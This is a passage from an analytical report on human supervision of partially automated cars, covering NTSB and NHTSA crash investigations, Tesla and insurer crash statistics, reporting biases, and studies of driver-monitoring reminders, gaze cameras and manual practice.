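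A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's gaze. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. During the final five seconds, he kept looking back at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked ahead for a total of 0.4 seconds during those five seconds, and in another that he did so for about one second. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

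The car's monitoring system still classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, because even a brief look ahead reset its timer. The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. Without the recording, investigators would have had little evidence to check his account against.

The NTSB attributed the Ford driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. It inferred this from his glances, the earlier warnings and evidence that he understood the system's limits. Drivers also get distracted by screens when they drive by hand, so the inference isn't certain, but it is reasonable because the Ford's automated steering had removed the drift that would probably have made a manual driver look up.

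The NTSB's second case is much harder to attribute to automation. Eight days later, another hands-free Ford of the same model hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in roadworks in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked. The camera recorded the driver's eyes as facing forward for the last five seconds, but a still image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same direction.

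The driver had also been drinking, and investigators estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit. In its synopsis, the NTSB names the probable cause as impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction from overreliance. Nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether she would have driven better by hand.

Speed made the crash worse, regardless of the driver's attention. She was driving at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, which gave the car about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. The higher speed also cut the time the stopped cars were visible to her from about eight seconds to five. Ford's system allowed hands-free driving in roadworks and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. If automation encourages people to drive faster, harm per accident can rise without any change in attention.

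### Full Self-Driving in glare and dust

NHTSA is now investigating a different weakness in Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in which sun glare, airborne dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras the system relies on. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

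Glare and dust can also impair the driver's view, so the car and the driver may fail together even if the driver is watching closely. This would be an example of the positive covariance that Strigini and colleagues describe. The public documents don't show where the nine drivers were looking, so complacency is only one possible explanation.

NHTSA has concentrated on the missing warnings. In its 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency suggests that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene. An early alert would have signaled the need to intervene, so the drivers would not have had to notice it themselves.

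In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing a better way to detect poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will look at six more recent incidents. The upgrade means NHTSA has found signs of a real problem, but according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency could still close the case without finding a defect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counted it as one of three concurrent investigations of Full Self-Driving.

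### Krikorian's account of his own crash

Investigators usually have to infer what a driver was thinking, but Raffi Krikorian, a former Uber manager who left the company before the Tempe crash, has described his own crash in some detail. In autumn 2025, he was taking his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area in his Tesla, with Full Self-Driving on, along a route they had driven hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, but the car hit a wall. He had a concussion and the car was a write-off, but his children were unhurt.

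Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and noticed that something was wrong, unlike a driver looking at a phone. By his own account, he had got used to monitoring instead of steering, and had a fraction of a second to go from passenger to driver. In the essay quoted by DSHR's Blog, he argues that a machine that often fails keeps people alert, and that the dangerous machine is one that works almost perfectly.

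His experience fits that argument but can't confirm it. He says he doesn't know enough to blame Tesla's technology, and no investigator has published an analysis of the car's data. When he turned the wheel, he might have prevented a worse crash, made no difference or helped cause this one. The injuries were fairly mild, probably because the car was turning on a residential street, but the same confusion at motorway speed could have killed someone.

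Krikorian is also concerned about who takes the blame. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who argues that people absorb the blame when complex automated systems fail, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the Tempe case, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but brought no criminal charges against Uber.

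### How early accounts of the Katy crash misled

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The sheriff's office said that the driver had been using an automated driving assistance system, which news outlets identified as Autopilot in early headlines. He told police that he had passed out while using it, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The crash seemed to be a clear example of a system failing while the driver supervising it was unconscious.

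Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account, writing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and that the car had reached 73 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supports Tesla's account of how the driver used the accelerator. Data from the car showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

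The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal or state whether he was conscious at the time. Some later coverage was nonetheless too quick to absolve the software. The Next Web reported that the NTSB had found the driver, not the software, responsible for the crash, and Fortune (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame.

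On the present evidence, the Katy crash should not count as an automation failure that the driver missed. The system may have made no mistake before the driver overrode it, and the extreme speed resulted from his own action rather than a late response. Including the crash in an average would make supervised automation look more dangerous for a reason unrelated to monitoring.

The same caution applies to recent reports that a system was "engaged". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash that killed a man in another vehicle's path, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify further deaths. Tesla's published records of each crash are partly redacted. Full Self-Driving was also engaged in Katy, so one can't tell from the word whether the system failed, the driver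 missed the failure or the driver had overridden the system. For its visibility investigation, NHTSA asks about any crash in which Full Self-Driving was on at some point in the 15 seconds beforehand, which would include crashes after the driver had taken over.

### Failures that supervisors caught

An investigation starts from an accident, so even an accurate one can't show how often supervisors prevent accidents. Suppose one group of drivers faces 10,000 automation failures and crashes in 100 of them, while another faces 1,000 and also crashes in 100. In both groups, 82 of the 100 crashes involve little or no braking. The second group is ten times as likely to miss a failure, but an investigator who sees only the crashes can't detect the difference. NHTSA's figure of 82% could therefore come from drivers who catch nearly all failures, so it isn't the probability that a driver misses one.

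Investigators also choose serious accidents. The NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes, usually fatal ones. A driver who looks up late and bumps the car ahead at 10 mph may never report it. The average harm in investigated crashes will therefore be far higher than in all crashes, regardless of how well people supervise.

Aviation investigators can partly correct for studying only accidents, because airlines also keep flight data and crew reports from flights that land safely. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, the BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings. None of them crashed, although their crews also worked with highly reliable autopilots. Long experience of automation therefore didn't usually lead to an accident when the readings failed.

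Similar records may already exist for cars. The driver-monitoring computer in the San Antonio Ford saves a few seconds of gaze data after a crash, and also when automatic emergency braking activates or the driver slows suddenly while the automation is on. It could capture some failures that drivers caught at the last moment, but it doesn't save data when a driver notices the stopped car early and slows gently.

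## Crash rates and injury severity in large datasets

Investigators choose serious accidents, but police forces, insurers and manufacturers also record ordinary ones, and some of them know how far the cars drove. Researchers can use these records to study whether cars with partial automation crash less often and whether their crashes are worse.

### Nissan and BMW cars with and without the system

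The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US. In 2021 it compared cars of the same model with different driving aids (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, such claims were 13% lower with warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control as well. BMW's Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

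Insurance claims don't show what road a car was on, and many are for low-speed bumps that a motorway system could not prevent, so the total could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police-reported crashes of the same Nissans and BMWs in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which a Level 2 system might prevent, and analysed motorways separately from slow roads. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with those that had only emergency braking (for rear-end crashes) or lane departure prevention (for lane-departure crashes).

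| Crash rate with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Cars with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Drivers have little reason to use the system on slow roads, and below 37 mph it keeps the car centred only when there is another vehicle to follow. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should be large on motorways and close to zero on slow roads, but it was larger on slow roads.

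Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues of that age came with poorly rated headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. On motorways in the dark, the cars with ProPILOT Assist had a 43% lower lane departure rate. IIHS had found earlier that better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so headlights probably don't explain the whole difference.

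BMW's system made no significant difference to lane departures on either kind of road. Cicchino could not test its effect on rear-end crashes, because the BMWs that had it also had a better emergency braking system.

Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Her study doesn't show that it causes them either. She knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on, so any effect would look smaller than it is. If drivers used it for 20% of their motorway miles and it halved their crash rate on those miles, motorway crashes would fall by only 10%. If it doubled the rate, they would rise by 20%. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems do much more of the driving.

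### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla's cars record whether Full Self-Driving is on, so the company can count miles and collisions separately for each mode. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the North American figures for the previous 12 months that Tesla was publishing on 27 October 2026.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
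|---|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving on | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Manual Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Manual Tesla from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average (Tesla's estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. In a minor collision, none of these deploys, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds beforehand, whoever was at fault.

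On these figures, cars using Full Self-Driving go nine times as far between major collisions as the average American car, and three times as far as manually driven Teslas. The ratio to manually driven Teslas has risen from 2.4 in February, when Teslarati (2026) reported 5,300,676 miles between major collisions with the system and 2,175,763 without it.

The comparison with the US average is the weaker of the two. Koopman, the safety researcher behind the valley of degraded supervision, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. The two figures also count different crashes. Tesla says its US average comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A crash that requires a tow but doesn't deploy the airbags can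 therefore count toward the US average but not toward Tesla's figure. Tesla also had no national split between highways and other roads, so it used the proportions from its own manually driven fleet.

Comparing Teslas with the system on and off avoids most of these problems. When Koopman did this with Tesla's November 2025 highway figures, the claimed advantage shrank from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8. Several objections still apply:

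- **Drivers.** People who pay for Full Self-Driving may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners.
- **Conditions.** Like the commuters in the Utah study, Tesla drivers may use the system less in difficult conditions, so the harder miles count as manual driving.
- **The five-second window.** If a driver takes over six seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual. NHTSA asks for reports of crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was on.
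- **Missing crashes.** A violent crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. This biases the comparison only if it happens more often with the system on.

Differences in the definition of a crash can distort comparisons more than any of these biases. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed once every 57,000 miles and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver, which made the robotaxis seem to crash four times as often. The 14 robotaxi crashes came from reports that can include contacts much lighter than those that change a vehicle's speed by 8 km/h, so the true ratio could be quite different.

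### Adjusting for the type of road

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports the company's application for European approval, has enough data to adjust for one of the missing factors. It lists miles and collisions on four classes of North American road from January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In the table, "manual" means manual driving in Teslas with active safety features.

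| Road | Share of Full Self-Driving miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
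| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

Across all roads, the rate of major collisions was 61% lower with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. But people used the system disproportionately on highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile. If manual driving had taken place on the same mix of roads, its rate would have been 0.394 instead of 0.507, and the difference would have been 49% rather than 61%.

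Tesla acknowledges that its figures are not causal estimates and that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. The Full Self-Driving miles come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual miles include older cars.

The remaining bias could be large. Among the Nissans, differences between cars and owners seem to have produced a 43% gap in rear-end crashes on roads where the system was hardly in use. A bias of that size could explain most of Tesla's result, but hiding a large increase in danger would take a much larger one. If the system actually doubled the rate of major collisions, drivers would have to be using it in conditions about four times as safe as usual for the same class of road to produce Tesla's result.

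Tesla's figures therefore make a large rise in crash frequency unlikely, but they don't establish that the system halves it. They also measure the car and its supervisor together, so they can't show how well the car would do unsupervised.

### Injuries in Level 2 and Level 4 crashes

Cars can crash less often and still have worse crashes. Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024) assembled one of the larger datasets on severity for *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*. It includes 1,001 crashes of Level 2 cars from NHTSA's records and 548 crashes of Level 4 cars from California's.

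| | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On a highway | 67% | 2% |
| At an intersection or on a local street | 32% | 94% |
| At 20 mph or less | 13% | 80% |
| At 60 mph or more | 16% | 2% |
| No injury | 89% | 66% |
| Minor injury | 5% | 26% |
| Moderate injury or worse, including death | 6% | 8% |

The Level 2 and Level 4 crashes differ too much for the last three rows to show that Level 2 crashes are milder. Most of the Level 2 cars were on highways, while nearly all the Level 4 cars were in urban settings, usually moving slowly. Test drivers or remote staff were operating most of the Level 4 cars, while ordinary customers were operating nearly all the Level 2 cars.

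The reporting rules also differed. California requires a report of any collision that causes damage, injury or death. At the time, NHTSA required one for a Level 2 car only if the crash killed someone, put someone in hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. That threshold excludes mild crashes, so the reported Level 2 crashes should be more severe on average than all Level 2 crashes.

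The Level 2 crashes in the dataset look milder rather than more severe, which suggests a problem with the data. Only 8% set off an airbag, 8% needed a tow, 2% involved a pedestrian and 6% caused a moderate or worse injury. Together these groups cover at most about a quarter of the crashes, and most of the others should not have needed a report. Perhaps the researchers coded blank entries as "no". The figure of 89% without injuries could have the same flaw.

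Ding and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each dataset, after tests showed that a single model would fit significantly worse. They did not try to estimate which level causes worse injuries. In the Level 2 model, a dry road lowered the probability of a moderate or severe injury by about two percentage points. The final model doesn't include speed or anything about the driver's attention, so it can't show whether late braking made the crashes worse.

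The claim about severity concerns what happens when the same kind of supervised car becomes more reliable. Even a perfect comparison between Level 2 and Level 4 cars would not test this, because most of the cars differ in far more than how closely a person supervises them.

### Which crashes reach the regulator

Different reporting thresholds can make identical cars appear to differ in crash severity. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 police-reported crashes, and airbags deploy in 180 of them, including all 50 that cause serious injuries. A manufacturer that reports every crash will show serious injuries in 5% of its crashes, while one that learns only of the airbag crashes will show them in 28%.

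Tesla is close to the second case because it receives data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. It can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked about Level 2 systems relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may learn about different crashes, and later.

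NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the crash-reporting rules from 16 June 2025. According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a tow is no longer enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable. Manufacturers must still report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys or the crash involves a vulnerable road user. For cars at Level 3 and above, a tow still makes a crash reportable, but less severe crashes are now reportable only if they exceed a property-damage threshold. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports and no longer requires scheduled updates when there is nothing new to add.

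These changes make severity harder to track over time. Dropping crashes that needed only a tow removes some of the milder Level 2 cases, so the average severity of reported crashes will tend to rise after June 2025 even if driving stays the same. In October 2025, Mondaq reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent. Reports have continued since then.

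NHTSA also doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their cars drive. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, but mileage was also growing fast. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critical newsletter writer, counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. According to Teslarati, owners drove 4.25 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025 and were on course for about 10 billion in 2026, so most of the increase probably comes from extra driving. The share of those miles driven away from highways also rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports, which would raise the collision rate even if the system hadn't changed.

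### Whether Tesla's collisions have become more severe

Tesla's European dashboard gives counts of both major and minor collisions, which allows a rough test of severity. The percentages below are the share of all recorded collisions that were major. Tesla doesn't publish them, but they follow from its counts for January to October of each year.

| Road | Full Self-Driving, 2024 | Full Self-Driving, 2025 | Manual, 2025 |
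|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 19% (29 of 152) | 23% (142 of 624) | 20% |
| Arterial | 19% (10 of 52) | 20% (29 of 146) | 24% |
| Urban collector | 28% (53 of 188) | 27% (162 of 597) | 26% |
| Local access | 29% (14 of 48) | 29% (49 of 168) | 26% |
| All roads | 24.1% (106 of 440) | 24.9% (382 of 1,535) | 24.7% |

The share of collisions that were major was almost the same with Full Self-Driving as with manual driving. If inattentive supervision made the average collision much worse, the share should be larger with Full Self-Driving. On highways, where drivers are most likely to look away for long periods, it was 2.5 percentage points higher with the system on, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

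The change from 2024 to 2025 tests the claim more directly, because Tesla says disengagements became rarer over this period. The share of major collisions hardly changed, although the numbers are small enough to be consistent with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about five. Major collisions became less frequent. In 2025 there were 382, which is 29% fewer than the 539 that the 2024 rates would have produced on the same mix of roads.

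The October 2026 figures support the same conclusion, though they are not broken down by road type. Major collisions made up about 23% of all collisions with Full Self-Driving and 25% in manual driving.

This is the most direct evidence available on severity in ordinary use, and it shows no sign of an increase. But airbag deployment is a crude measure. A crash that sets off the airbags at 25 mph and one that kills everyone at 75 mph both count as major, so collisions could become much deadlier without changing the share classed as major. The counts also include collisions in which another driver hit the Tesla. The person supervising the Tesla may have had no chance of preventing these, so including them makes any effect of inattention look smaller.

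Collisions with pedestrians may be missing from Tesla's crash data. When a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 30 m/s, the car slows by only about 1.1 m/s, or 4 km/h. The person would almost certainly die, but the crash would count only if it set off a restraint, because the change in speed is half what Tesla requires for even a minor collision.

When something goes wrong, a crash may also be more likely with Full Self-Driving on than in manual driving. In the 2025 data, cars using Full Self-Driving had about 23 recorded collisions for every 1,000 activations of automatic emergency braking, compared with 11 for manually driven Teslas. Activations per mile were 73% to 84% lower with Full Self-Driving on, depending on the road, so collisions were rarer overall, even though each emergency seemed about twice as likely to end in one.

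The higher ratio could arise because supervisors notice emergencies late. It could also arise because the car avoids easy emergencies, such as those caused by following too closely, and leaves mainly the difficult ones. Many collisions also involve no emergency braking by the Tesla, for example when another car hits it from behind. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of inattention, and it concerns how often emergencies become collisions, not how severe those collisions are.

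### Disengagements and severity

Operators of test fleets in California file disengagement reports and a separate report for each collision. A researcher could also match the two to see whether a company's collisions become more serious as its miles per disengagement rise.

No published study appears to have related disengagement rates to injury severity. Ding and colleagues used the collision reports to study injuries but did not include disengagement rates in their model. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) analysed 51 months of Waymo's disengagements but did not relate them to the severity of Waymo's collisions.

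Zhao and colleagues wanted to forecast disengagements while engineers kept changing the software. They took models that software engineers use to predict when bugs will appear, checked each model's past forecasts against what happened, and corrected for its errors. They judged the result useful for planning tests. A forecast of the disengagement rate isn't a forecast of safety, because the rate also depends on the safety drivers. To use the rate as evidence of safety, an assessor would have to work out how the driving software, the safety drivers and the car's backup systems affect one another.

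Deaths would be a more direct measure, but Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Disengagements happen far more often, but a successful one prevents the crash, which leaves no injury severity to measure.

The California collision data would probably be too sparse in any case. About 44 of the 548 Level 4 crashes (8%) caused a moderate or worse injury, and these were spread over nine years and many companies. In 45% of all the crashes, the point of contact was the rear of the test car, so the safety driver often had little chance of affecting the outcome.

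### A study that could settle the severity claim

The cleanest test would compare two versions of the same system that fail at different rates. Manufacturers already release software updates in stages, so a manufacturer could choose at random which cars receive a more reliable version first. The drivers, cars and roads in the two groups would then be similar on average. Randomly timed free trials could also show whether having the system at all makes a difference. Researchers would need to count every mile driven, including manual ones, so that drivers' choices about when to switch the system on didn't bias the result.

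For each version, the researchers would need five kinds of data:

1. **Roads and speeds.** They would match driving by road, speed, traffic, weather and light. Speed needs particular care, because a driver who trusts the system more may set it to go faster, and that is itself an effect of the update.
2. **System state.** They would record whether the automation was on throughout the 30 seconds before a crash, and who was steering and braking at each moment.
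3. **All crashes.** They would combine the cars' own data with police, insurance and hospital records, so as to include light bumps, pedestrians and crashes that destroyed the antenna. Impact speed and everyone's injuries would matter more than whether an airbag deployed.
4. **Exposure to failures.** They would count the failures that drivers caught as well as those they missed. Simulating each takeover, as Waymo did, would find many of the caught failures. Checking a random sample of uneventful driving would find some that nobody noticed.
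5. **Driver gaze.** They would record where the driver was looking before every failure, whether or not it led to a crash.

Researchers could use this data to estimate the failure rate, the miss probability and the harm per accident separately. If the severity claim is right, cars with the more reliable version will hit similar obstacles at higher speeds after similar failures, and longer glances away from the road will account for much of the difference in speed. Comparing similar failures also removes the case-mix effect.

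The study would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share of collisions that are major, researchers would need about 1,250 collisions with each version. At Full Self-Driving's 2025 collision rate, that would take about 1.6 billion miles per version. If only a third of the collisions involved an automation failure, the total for both versions would be about 9.3 billion miles, close to what Tesla's North American cars now drive with the system in a year. Measuring impact speed directly should require fewer miles, because it distinguishes crash severity more finely than a count of airbag deployments.

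No public dataset from 2025–2026 meets all these requirements.

| Requirement | NHTSA's crash reports | Tesla's European dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Matched roads and speeds | No | Road class only |
| System state | Whether it was on within 30 seconds | Whether it was on within five seconds |
| All crashes | Only above a threshold | Only above a threshold |
| Miles driven | No | Yes |
| Number of automation failures | No | No |
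| Driver gaze before each crash | No | No |

Tesla's dashboard comes closest, and the company may already hold some of the missing data. It publishes data on attention, but separately from collisions. On North American highways, its driver-monitoring system recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving on and 1.34 in manual driving. This could mean that Full Self-Driving keeps drivers more alert, that tired people prefer to drive manually, or that people drive manually at different times of day.

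Tesla has also linked its monitoring data to 513 million lane changes made by the system. In 2.5% of them, the monitoring system had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds. If Tesla published the same figure for its 1,579 major collisions, along with the speed of each impact, outsiders could check whether distracted drivers crash at higher speeds.

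## Tests of measures that keep supervisors attentive

Public crash data doesn't link drivers' attention to crash severity, but designers can still try to reduce the harm. In the formula H = f × m × s, alerts and practice aim to lower the miss probability, m, while emergency braking and lower speeds reduce the harm per accident, s. Earlier warnings, automatic stopping and driverless operation make the outcome depend less on the supervisor. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

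### Reminders to hold the wheel

The simplest driver monitor is a torque sensor in the steering column, which registers a slight turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver is supervising. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, and it can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. In the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the system had been on for 37 minutes but had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

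Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to such a sensor. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and recorded a month of driving that included 12,161 miles on Autopilot. When the sensor detected no turning force, the car displayed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

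| Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reminder only | 262 | 331 | 26% more |
| Escalated alert | 4.2 | 1.5 | 64% fewer |

The drop in escalated alerts suggests that drivers became more responsive. Lockouts also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and initial reminders ended about 0.4 seconds sooner. Drivers may instead have learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey favours this explanation, arguing that the system trains people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

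Data on drivers' hands supports Harkey's view. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alerts, so most reminders were false alarms. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. Reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers already touching it fell from about 210 to 140. Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks, but in week four they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the alert ended than in week one.

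Around the time of an initial reminder, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and more time on other activities in week four than in week one. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before an initial reminder and 56% of the time during it.

Both explanations can be partly right. It seems that escalation discouraged the longest lapses, while drivers got used to the initial reminders and worked around them. Multiplying the alert rates by the average alert lengths gives about 970 seconds of alerts per 1,000 miles in week one and 1,040 in week four, so total alert time rose slightly as long alerts became rarer. If lapses of attention changed in the same way, harm per accident could fall even as the miss probability rose.

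The study can't show whether either happened, because it didn't measure crashes or missed hazards. It also had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to both an unfamiliar car and Autopilot. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts largely reflects one person's behaviour.

In theory, lockouts have an advantage over other incentives because the threat of losing the system doesn't depend on how often it fails. A driver's reason to watch normally weakens as failures become rarer. In the earlier example of a car that fails once in 10,000 hours, hardly watching costs the driver 50 cents an hour less than casual watching. A penalty worth more than 50 cents an hour would make casual watching the better choice, provided that the driver could avoid the penalty only by watching, and not just by nudging the wheel.

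### Cameras that follow the driver's gaze

A camera facing the driver can estimate where the driver is looking, which is a much closer measure of attention. But the system still needs a rule for which glances count as inattentive, and the Ford in San Antonio counted even a 0.2-second look at the road as attention.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. As the NTSB describes them, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The Ford driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system built to these criteria should have warned him about his repeated glances. But he had already received two warnings in that time and had looked away again after each, so another warning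 might not have prevented the crash.

The camera in the Philadelphia Ford also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at a phone at the top of the steering wheel from one looking at the road. NTSB investigators confirmed this with a volunteer in a similar car. Euro NCAP now requires cars to detect phone use in that position.

Drivers may defeat the camera on purpose. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from this year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera covered or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. The videos don't show how common sleeping is, but they suggest some drivers can get past the safeguards, at least briefly.

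Even a perfect gaze camera can't detect whether a driver understands that the car is about to fail. In Volvo's track experiments, some of the drivers who crashed were looking straight at the obstacle.

Comparing a driver's gaze with what is outside the car is one way to get closer to measuring what the driver understands. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) combines a camera's estimate of head direction with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers tested the method in Sydney on seven people playing the role of safety driver. It classed attention as low in ten of 25 passes through a junction and regular in the other 15. But the classifier divides any data into two groups, and the researchers didn't check whether people in the "low" group missed more hazards. The measurement is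 promising, but nobody yet knows whether warnings based on it would help.

### Practice by hand

Periodically returning control to supervisors could maintain their skills and remind them what situations the machine handles. Parasuraman and colleagues tested part of this idea in a flight simulation in 1992. Eighteen people repeatedly did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to automation for ten minutes, and took it back for another ten. Six others worked without automation throughout. The people who used automation showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed manual control.

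That experiment shows that short spells of automation need not damage skill, but it does not show whether manual spells improve monitoring. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested that in 1996. People supervised an automated gauge task while doing two other tasks by hand, and for the first 40 minutes they caught few of the automation's failures. Some then did the gauge task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

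This is direct evidence that practice can lower the miss probability, but only over a short session with frequent failures. In a car, the practice also adds risk if driving by hand is more dangerous than supervising. Suppose manual driving causes twice as many accidents per hour as supervised driving, and a car makes its driver take over for ten minutes in every hour. Accidents during the other 50 minutes then have to fall by more than 20% for the policy to reduce accidents overall.

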